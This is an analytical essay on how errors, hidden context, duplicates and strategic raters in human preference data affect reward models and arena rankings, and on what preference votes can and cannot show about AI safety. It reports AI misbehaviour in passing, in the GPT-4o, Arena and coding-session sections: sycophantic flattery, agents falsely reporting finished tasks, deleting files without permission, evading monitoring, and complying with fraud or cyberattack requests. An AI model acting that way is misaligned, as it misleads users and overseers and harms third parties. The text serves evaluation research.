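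People often disagree about these comparisons. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters 63% of the time, and 50 new participants agreed with the labels only 56% of the time. If two people shared one standard and made independent mistakes equally often, 63% agreement would mean each was wrong about a quarter of the time. But some of the disagreement may come from different tastes, so the error rate could be lower.

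### What wrong labels do

As in an arena, random errors shrink the gaps between scores before they change the order. Reversing a random 30% of the labels would cut a 70% preference to 58%, but with enough data the order stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed.

Wu reversed between 10% and 50% of the preference labels in the HH-RLHF dataset and trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters. In the smaller model, reversing 10% of labels lowered accuracy on the test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy was still above 61% with 30% reversed and fell to chance at 50%. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank much sooner. It halved when 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

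Shrinking all the reward gaps equally doesn't change which answer scores highest. In training, it has the same effect as a larger β, so the language model changes less. Wu, however, treats the halved gap as the loss of half the signal.

How often the model's choices change is a better measure of harm. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller reward model picked a different answer from the clean version on 11% of test pairs, and with 30% reversed it did so on 20%. Some of these changes would occur between any two training runs. Reversing 30% of labels also raised the correlation between score and answer length from 0.16 to 0.29.

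*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found a gradual decline. Its reward model scored 84.3% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, when trained on clean labels, 75.7% when half the labels were random, and 53.2% when all were. A random label is right half the time, so making half the labels random leaves about a quarter of them wrong. This explains why the model did much better than Wu's did with half the labels reversed.

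#### Effects on chosen answers

Wu tested whether label errors affect the answers a system gives by generating 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and selecting the one each reward model scored highest. The reward model trained on clean labels then scored the selected answers. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less these answers improved on a random choice, and with 50% reversed they were no better.

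Every reward model gave its chosen answer a higher score when it had more answers to choose from, including the model trained with half its labels reversed. Wu calls this an illusion of improvement, but the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 8, whatever the scores mean. The judge is a bigger limitation because it learned from the original HH-RLHF labels and shares their errors, and no people rated the chosen answers.

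#### Errors that follow a pattern

Wu also used score gaps to choose which 30% of the labels to reverse. Reversing the pairs with the smallest gaps changed the smaller model's choice on 40% of test pairs, while reversing those with the largest gaps changed it on 23%. Wu attributes this to close pairs supplying much of what a reward model learns. The result is surprising, because a reversed label on a clear pair contradicts the other data more strongly, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the result.

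Processing mistakes can be worse than careless raters. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset labelled by AI. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples, and people found the bug only by inspecting the data months after its release. Someone who can add or alter labels could also poison a dataset to teach a model a particular behaviour.

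### Finding harmful labels

The influence calculation used to audit leaderboards also works approximately for reward models. Min, Lee and colleagues used it to estimate how much each label raises the reward model's loss on a small set of trusted examples. The labels that raise this loss the most are most likely to be harmful.

Calculating influence is much harder for a reward model than for an arena because the reward model's network has millions of adjustable numbers, instead of one score for each model being ranked. The researchers compressed the data needed for each label from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 labels, the compression took 11 hours, and the influence calculation then took about a minute and a half.

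One test of the method used 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs, with 6.6% of the labels reversed to favour longer answers. Given one reversed and one unreversed label, the method ranked the reversed one as more harmful 80% of the time. When 4.2% of labels were instead reversed to favour flattering or overly agreeable answers, it did so 71% of the time. Other scoring methods reached about 60%.

The researchers then applied the method to the original labels. Of the 100 labels it ranked most harmful, people judged 47 wrong, 38 correct and 15 to be ties. They judged 13 of 100 random labels wrong. Influence is therefore a good way to choose which labels to check first, but deleting the highest-ranked labels automatically would also remove many correct ones.

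Which labels count as harmful depends on the trusted examples. The search that found the 100 labels used trusted examples in which the better answer was also short, so it was designed to find labels that favoured length. Fifty trusted examples were enough for good results. But when the trusted examples came from a different dataset, the success rate in the test with reversed labels fell from 80% to 62%.

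These studies either measure the average harm from errors or look for wrong labels. They don't search for the smallest set of labels that would change what a trained model does. Such a search would be the closest equivalent to the leaderboard audits.

### Nearly unanimous preferences

Pairs on which almost everyone agrees can also make a reward model unstable. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, studied how the Bradley-Terry model predicts a comparison that nobody has made. It multiplies odds:

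odds of A over C = odds of A over B × odds of B over C

Suppose raters prefer A to B 99% of the time and B to C only 1% of the time. The model multiplies the odds, 99 and 1/99, and predicts an even split between A and C. If nine more of every 1,000 votes between A and B go to A, its share rises to 99.9%, the odds become 999, and the predicted chance that A beats C jumps from 50% to 91%.

The prediction is unstable because A and C are both far better than B, so votes comparing each with B give little evidence about whether A or C is better. By the earlier formula for common opponents, 1,000 votes on each of these lopsided pairs give as much information about how A compares with C as 20 direct votes would.

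Xu and Kankanhalli tested this by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the language model to the preference labels without a separate reward model. In the data, the first animal beat the second 99% of the time, and no example compared the first with the third. They varied the second animal's win rate over the third from 0% to 100%. Small changes in the data sometimes moved the model's preference between the first and third from near 0% to near 100%. Some jumps occurred where the theory didn't predict them. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that the model's existing biases or difficulties in training could explain these.

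Real preference data rarely contain three answers linked so neatly, and a reward model can also learn from other answers with similar features. The result matters most for datasets that mainly compare good answers with terrible ones, as safety datasets may. A model trained on these comparisons can learn to avoid the terrible answers without learning which good answer is best. Adding direct comparisons between good answers would help. Xu and Kankanhalli also suggest asking raters to rank three or more answers, which makes the predictions less sensitive but costs more.

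### Labels with different aims

HH-RLHF combines labels from raters who followed different instructions. An answer that explains how to pick a lock may win if the rater judges helpfulness and lose if the rater judges harmlessness. If the dataset doesn't record which instruction applied, the reward model cannot distinguish these cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context.

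They tested its effect with 187 jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, they checked whether the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. They also measured how often it correctly predicted the helpfulness labels.

| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
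| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both mixed | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that raters judged by different standards. Cautious scoring ranks answers by the low end of their range, so an answer that some raters would strongly reject gets a low score.

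With cautious scoring, the distributional model failed on 25 prompts, compared with 47 for the ordinary model trained on the same mixed labels, and its helpfulness accuracy was only two points lower. The improvement came from the caution, because the distributional model did worse than the ordinary one when it used average scores. The experiment tested only how reward models score answers, not how a chatbot trained with them behaves.

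#### What later work added

When labels are anonymous, groups of raters with different average strengths of preference can produce identical votes. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the resulting error in a reward model can be arbitrarily large, even with unlimited labels and only two types of rater and two answers.

Shirali and colleagues show that DPO can partly correct for differences in taste if each label comes with a second one known to be from the same rater. An exact correction is possible if every type of rater judges every pair, but it can use only the pairs on which all types agree. Making full use of the data requires a separate reward model for each type, which takes more compute and storage.

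Instructions explain only some disagreements. Wu cites research that found diverging preferences in over 30% of examples, mostly for systematic reasons. If each pair has only one label, a dataset builder can't identify contested pairs like those that divided experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref.

### Near-duplicate answers

Language models write most of the answers in preference datasets, and they often write similar ones. Procaccia and colleagues prove that near-copies can shift a reward model's scores, much as clones shift an arena's ranking. In their example, three groups of raters, making up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population, have different favourites among answers A, B and C. The table shows each answer's average share of votes won against the other answers.

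| Answer | Original three | After adding a copy of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 54.5% | 51.4% |
| B | 50.0% | 54.6% |
| C | 45.5% | 47.0% |

The copy of C raises B's score, because B usually beats C, and lowers A's, because A usually loses to C. The reward model now scores B highest. This can happen by accident, because a model that often gives the same answer adds many copies to the data.

The proposed correction gives each answer a weight based on how unusual it is. If every possible answer is a point on a map, with similar answers close together, an answer's weight is the share of the map closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two answers' weights. An exact copy of C would split C's weight with the original, so A would come first again.

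A near-copy has almost the same effect as an exact copy. For example, on a square map with sides of length 1, an answer in one corner has a weight of 0.375. Adding another answer 0.1 away gives the two a combined weight of 0.42, and this total approaches 0.375 as the copy gets closer.

Procaccia and colleagues tested this with simulated raters who judged descriptions of Paris. Some raters cared most about food, others about art or romance. An ordinary reward model gave descriptions of romance the highest average score at first, but descriptions of art scored highest after the researchers added near-copies. The weighted version gave about the same scores in both cases.

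The test used one prompt and an AI in place of human raters. The researchers warn that ordinary answers may not fall into such distinct groups. The proof also assumes many votes on every pair, whereas in most datasets each answer appears in only one comparison. The researchers suggest grouping similar answers and treating each group as one option. The result would depend on how similarity is measured, since two answers can differ by one word and have opposite meanings.

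### Raters who misreport their preferences

A rater who wants to influence a model may do better by exaggerating than by answering honestly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters, one who cares only about detail and one who cares only about tone. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on tone.

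If both raters are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so a method that maximises total value chooses A. But the first rater can pretend to dislike good tone as much as they like detail. Their reported value for A is then 0, which lowers A's reported total to 0.5, below B's 0.75. The method now chooses B, which raises the first rater's true value from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the second rater's from 0.5 to 0.

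A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method gives k raters at most 1/k of the total value they would get from the best possible model. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options. Either can be terrible for the raters overall. With 100 raters, the method can therefore guarantee no more than 1% of the best possible value, though typical results could be far better.

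As a compromise, the researchers estimate how much each rater values each quality and take the median. Suppose five raters' true weights for tone are 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2. If the first rater reports −100 instead of 0, the average falls from 1.2 to −18.8, but the median stays at 1. To allow for uncertainty in the estimates, the researchers choose the model that does best under the least favourable plausible medians.

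With enough data, raters gain little from misreporting under this method, and the trained model approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and labels grow. The proof assumes that a rater's preferences depend on known qualities in a simple additive way and that a model can vary each quality independently. One part of the possible loss grows as k × √(d/n), where k is the number of raters, d is the number of qualities and n is the number of labels per rater. With 100 raters and 10 qualities, that part is small only if n is well above 100,000 or the formula's unstated constant is tiny.

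Paid raters who follow detailed instructions may have little reason to misreport. People who press feedback buttons in a public chatbot may have more reason to, if they want the chatbot to favour their views. Few of them would provide enough labels for the median method to work.

### Checks for a dataset builder

The cheapest check is to have the original rater label some pairs again, after enough time to forget them, and to have a second rater label the same pairs. If raters agree with themselves 90% of the time but with others only 70%, most of the disagreement comes from differences in taste, and filtering out careless raters won't remove it. Relabeling a thousand pairs would be enough to estimate each rate to within about three percentage points.

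Asking raters to explain their choices is a weaker check. In 200 trials, Wu showed participants the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them why. They noticed the switch only 9% of the time. A sensible explanation therefore doesn't confirm that the label is right, although failing to notice the switch doesn't prove that the original choice was arbitrary.

AI judges have a related problem. Wu had 13 language models choose between answers and then told them that the other answer was much better. The median model changed its choice in 91% of trials. An AI judge should therefore not see anyone else's verdict before giving its own.

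Each label should also include an anonymous rater code and a record of the rater's instructions. The codes take up almost no storage, and without them nobody can tell whether 500 unusual labels came from one person or from 500. They also allow developers to use Shirali and colleagues' correction or the median method. Recording the instructions would have prevented the hidden context in HH-RLHF. A developer could then have trained separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and decided openly how to combine them.

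Removal tests can show whether a result depends on a few raters. The builder first chooses a decision that matters, such as which of two candidate models to release or which stored answer to each test prompt scores highest. They then retrain the reward model in separate runs, leaving out one rater at a time, one source of prompts at a time, and the labels with the highest calculated influence.

Each result should be compared with what happens after removing the same number of labels at random, and after retraining on all the data with a different random seed. If leaving out one rater changes the decision and neither comparison does, the decision probably depends on that rater. If none of the three changes it, removing some other set of labels still might, as with leaderboards. Retraining a large language model every time would take too much compute, but retraining small reward models is practical.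 Wu trained 56 of them for his experiments.

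## Safety claims that rest on human preference

A developer may argue that its model is safer or better aligned (closer to what people intend) because people preferred its answers. This argument can fail in three ways. The ranking may be unstable, and slightly different votes would put another model ahead. The raters may not resemble the people who will use the model. The votes may also measure something other than safety.

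Collecting more votes only makes a ranking more stable. A million extra votes from English-speaking hobbyists provide little evidence about how a model treats Polish teenagers. If voters prefer confident answers, more votes only measure that preference more precisely. Reward models have the same problem, as the earlier jailbreak test of one trained only on helpfulness labels showed.

### A failure in one conversation in 1,000

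Suppose two models are equally good, except that one gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and loses the vote each time. It wins half of the other 999, so its share of the votes is 49.95%.

gap = 400 × log₁₀(0.4995 / 0.5005) = −0.35 Elo points

By the earlier formula, a gap this small needs about 3.8 million direct votes to reach significance, equal to about two fifths of all the votes on Arena's main text list.

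Reading the conversations is far more efficient. A reviewer who can recognise the dangerous answers has a 95% chance of finding at least one by reading about 3,000 of the model's conversations.

| Failure rate | Loss in Elo points | Direct votes needed | Conversations to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 35 | about 390 | about 30 |
| 1 in 100 | 3.5 | about 38,000 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.35 | about 3.8 million | about 3,000 |
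| 1 in 10,000 | 0.035 | about 380 million | about 30,000 |

If a failure becomes ten times rarer, detecting it takes a hundred times as many votes but only ten times as much reading. Votes are inefficient because nearly all of them compare ordinary answers, where the choice between equally good models is random. A reviewer who is reading for the failure can ignore those conversations.

Reading conversations also works better than counting votes when both models sometimes fail. Reviewers would need to read about 11,500 conversations from each model to tell a failure rate of 2 in 1,000 from a rate of 1 in 1,000. The rating gap is still 0.35 points, so detecting it would take 3.8 million votes.

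Small improvements elsewhere can hide the failures. One extra win in every 2,000 conversations, perhaps from a friendlier tone, would cancel the loss, because a lost vote counts the same whether the answer was dull or recommended a lethal dose of a drug.

#### Failures that voters miss or like

The calculation assumed that voters notice every failure and punish it. More generally,

change in score ≈ 695 × f × (w − 0.5)

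where f is the share of conversations in which the model fails and w is the share of those votes that it still wins. If voters miss half the failures and split evenly on them, w is 0.25. The loss is then only 0.17 points, and detecting it takes about 15 million votes. If w is above 0.5, the failures raise the model's score.

Voters can easily miss a failure when a model works as an agent, using tools to carry out a task. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with such agents. In several cases, an agent reported completing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. A user who trusted the report would have had no reason to rate the agent lower.

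In an arena, the person who makes a request also judges the responses, and some people want harmful ones. Someone who wants help with a scam will probably vote for the model that provides it, and the scam's victims don't get a vote.

### Asking raters which answer is safer

Developers can avoid some of these problems by asking raters directly which response is safer, using prompts likely to provoke failures. If a model fails on 1 in 10 of those prompts, a few hundred votes may be enough to detect the failures.

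In 2022, Anthropic reported separate Elo scores for helpfulness and harmlessness in its work on constitutional AI, a method that trains a model with AI feedback based on written principles. The scores came from comparisons by crowdworkers. Raters in Anthropic's earlier work had often rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the company told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The harmlessness scores therefore partly reflect the instructions, and scores collected under different instructions are not comparable.

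OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety document it published with the model in August 2025, also includes pairwise judgements. OpenAI asked 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement to test how the model handled requests about planning violent attacks. In blind comparisons with the older o3, the testers judged the reasoning version of GPT-5 safer about 65% of the time.

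This is much better evidence of safety than a general preference vote, because the raters had relevant expertise and judged the risk itself. But the number of raters limits its precision. If the rate at which each rater judged GPT-5 safer varied with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average would be uncertain by about 4 points either way, however many conversations each rater judged. That would still leave GPT-5 clearly ahead. The win rate also doesn't measure how dangerous either model is, because raters could judge one model safer 65% of the time whether both models give dangerous help or neither does.

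### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published a detailed explanation on 2 May.

According to that explanation, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

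Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

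OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that problems such as deception or unreliability could block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to offer users an optional trial phase, give hands-on testing more weight, and test for sycophancy.

A larger A/B test would probably not have prevented the mistake, because it would only have measured more precisely how much users liked the new version. The users in the test may have been typical of ChatGPT's users, but their immediate approval was a poor measure of whether flattery was good for them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine, so the case doesn't show that a few experts' doubts should always overrule user data.

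### Arena's Alignment Index

In October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which it describes as a measure of how well leading models "act in line with human intent". Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. The failures it found included deleting files without permission and falsely claiming to have made checks.

According to IT之家, the index mainly covers three behaviors: doing things the user didn't ask for, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Arena calls the last one "deceptive completion".

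These are much closer to safety than a vote for the better answer. How far the index avoids the problems of voting depends on who or what labels the sessions, which Arena doesn't specify in its short announcements. The nearest guide is the method Arena published in June 2026 for its general agent leaderboard, which doesn't use pairwise votes.

#### How Arena ranks agents

For that leaderboard, Arena assigns a model to each session at random and records how the work goes. The June version used five signals:

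| Signal | Source |
|---|---|
| Whether the user marks the task as a success | User's click |
| Whether praise outnumbers complaints | User's messages |
| Whether the user accepts a correction they asked for | User's messages |
| How quickly the agent recovers from a failed command | Computer's error reports |
| Whether the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | Record of tool calls |

For each signal, Arena estimates how much better or worse sessions go with a given model than with an average one. It averages these estimates across the signals and publishes 95% confidence intervals.

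This design removes one weakness of Bradley-Terry rankings. Adding a weak model or a clone changes the average against which Arena measures every model, but not which of two existing models had better sessions, so their order stays the same apart from random error. A provider that submits several copies could still benefit from luck.

Other criticisms still apply, because the sessions come from people who choose to use Arena's agent and three of the five signals depend on their reactions. Users may click to approve an agent that falsely reports success, and Arena noticed agents presenting incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". The Alignment Index presumably uses some other kind of label, since the same user signals would miss many of the failures it is meant to find.

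#### How precise the index can be

Ninety thousand sessions give each of the 27 models an average of about 3,300, which is enough to measure common failures but not rare ones. If a model seriously misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 sessions, Arena would expect about three cases. Observing three cases is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 400.

Some serious failures are common enough to measure. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them and severe evasion of monitoring in a similar share. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it couldn't convert.

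A model with a 2% failure rate over 3,300 sessions would have about 66 failures, and the uncertainty in that rate would be about half a percentage point either way, so two models with true rates of 2% and 2.5% would be hard to separate. Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth in the preliminary ranking, although Arena also names it among the highest-scoring models. Sixth place could mean a real difference from the leader or almost none, and only the intervals for the models' scores can show which.

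#### If an AI model labels the sessions

Paying people to read 90,000 long sessions would be expensive, so an AI judge is an obvious choice. It would catch some failures that users miss, because it can compare an agent's final report with the record of what the agent did. But in September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. An index labelled by a single model could therefore favour related models.

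*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) gives a test for whether an AI judge can replace people. Several people and the AI label the same modest set of examples. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the AI agrees with the remaining people about as well as that person did. In experiments with six models and ten datasets, the AI sometimes passed, depending on the model and the prompt.

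Passing the test shows that the AI is a reasonable substitute for those particular people. If they all overlook the same kind of failure, an AI that overlooks it too can still pass.

### Adding direct measures of harm

In July 2026, Arena launched a version of its rankings that considers factual accuracy as well as preference votes. Arena labelled the factuality of more than two million claims from about 170,000 comparisons, then combined these labels with the votes in one Bradley-Terry fit. Factuality has a weight of 25% by default.

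Arena says that models that are not factual will be "essentially unable" to reach the top. Whether that is true depends on how far a model leads on preference and trails on factuality. Suppose a model wins 60% of the preference votes against its rival but only 40% of the factuality comparisons. If factuality counts as a simple 25% share of the total, the model still wins 55% overall. A reader who cares mainly about accuracy needs to see the factuality result separately.

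Arena's ranking of agent safety, published on 3 December 2026, is based on the number of failures instead of votes. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports that Arena took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each one to 15 open-weight models five times. The requests involved cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. The models worked in a sandbox without internet access, and another AI model judged whether they had helped.

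| Model | Runs in which it complied | Requests it complied with at least once in five tries |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 3.6% | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 8.4% | – |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 44.2% | 68.3% |
| Average of all 15 | about 15% | 28.8% |

These differences hold up even if we cautiously treat the five runs of each request as a single observation. The gap between the two safest models in the table is then nearly four standard errors.

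MiniMax M3.1 Flash consistently refuses some requests and readily accepts others. When each request was repeated, the model complied in 44.2% of runs. If the tries were independent, it would have complied at least once with about 95% of the requests, but it did so with only 68.3%.

These differences would barely affect a preference ranking. If the 735 requests were all the dangerous ones in the 180,000 conversations, they made up 0.4% of the total. The difference between 3.6% and 44.2% compliance would then affect about 1 in 600 conversations. Even if every voter penalized the model for complying, its rating would fall by only about 0.6 Elo points, and people who make such requests are more likely to reward compliance.

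The final answer can also be misleading. 凤凰网 reports that in 29.5% of cases a model refused only after it had already taken action. A rater who saw only the refusal would judge the model safe.

Arena calls the ranking a preview. It covers no closed models, and nobody followed up on the models' answers as a real attacker might. The ranking also measures only one kind of safety. A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score, so Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also tests whether models answer harmless requests. That index combines four public tests with one that uses common techniques for getting around refusals.

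Developers also use several kinds of evidence. The main methods in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) are fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

### What preference evidence does well

Fixed tests can miss problems that nobody thought to include. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) describes an unusually broad test, with 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours in 24 models. It includes behaviours that ordinary users rarely see, such as scheming and resistance to correction. But people still had to choose the behaviours and write the scenarios. Arena's users bring their own problems, in more than a hundred languages, and may run into failures that no test designer expected.

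Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. IT之家 quotes Arena as arguing that fixed benchmarks stop working once this happens. Requests from real users are harder to recognise as tests because they usually aren't written as tests. They are also harder to train for than a published list of questions, although a provider can still tailor a model to the tastes of an arena's voters, as Meta did with a customised version of Llama 4 Maverick.

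Preference votes are useful for detecting harms that are common and visible to users. A new version that insults people, lectures them or refuses ordinary requests will lose votes. If it refused 5% of ordinary requests and lost every vote in those conversations, its rating would fall by about 17 Elo points, and a direct comparison would need only about 1,500 votes to detect the change. A refusal test built from dangerous prompts might not detect it.

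A sudden fall in how often people prefer a model is a good reason to look for a problem. A rise is weaker evidence of safety, because the model can gain votes by becoming more accurate, more flattering or more willing to help with harmful requests.

### What a sound claim would report

A developer that uses preference votes to support a safety claim should publish enough for readers to check each part of the argument.

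| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Who the raters were, how the developer recruited them and what question they answered | Shows whose judgement the result reflects, and whether they judged safety or general quality |
| Where the prompts came from and how many were dangerous | Shows which situations the result covers |
| The gap between the models and its interval, allowing for several votes from one person | Shows how much of the gap could be chance |
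| The fewest removed votes known to reverse the result, and the effect of leaving out each rater or group | Shows whether the result depends on a few votes or people |
| The number of severe failures, and how many conversations reviewers checked | Shows rare harms that the average hides |

The developer or the arena usually has to run the removal test. Arena says anyone can audit its leaderboard with the data it releases, but a removal test on part of the votes doesn't show how many removals would change the full ranking.

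*Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, and scores each for overreach and deception. Twenty-five involved both. Such a list shows what can go wrong and how badly, but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar sessions went well.

A count of zero severe failures also needs an uncertainty range. If reviewers find none in n independent conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. For example, finding none in 300 conversations is consistent with a rate as high as about 1 in 100.

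Suppose a developer reports that 300 raters cast 6,000 blind votes and preferred model A to model B 54% of the time, with an interval from 52% to 56%. Reversing the result would require removing more than 480 votes, and leaving out any one rater would not change it. Reviewers also read 10,000 conversations with each model and found 12 severe failures by A and two by B. The preference for A is real and stable, with a lead of 28 Elo points, but A is probably the more dangerous model. Its ten additional failures would have reduced that lead by only about a third of an Elo point.
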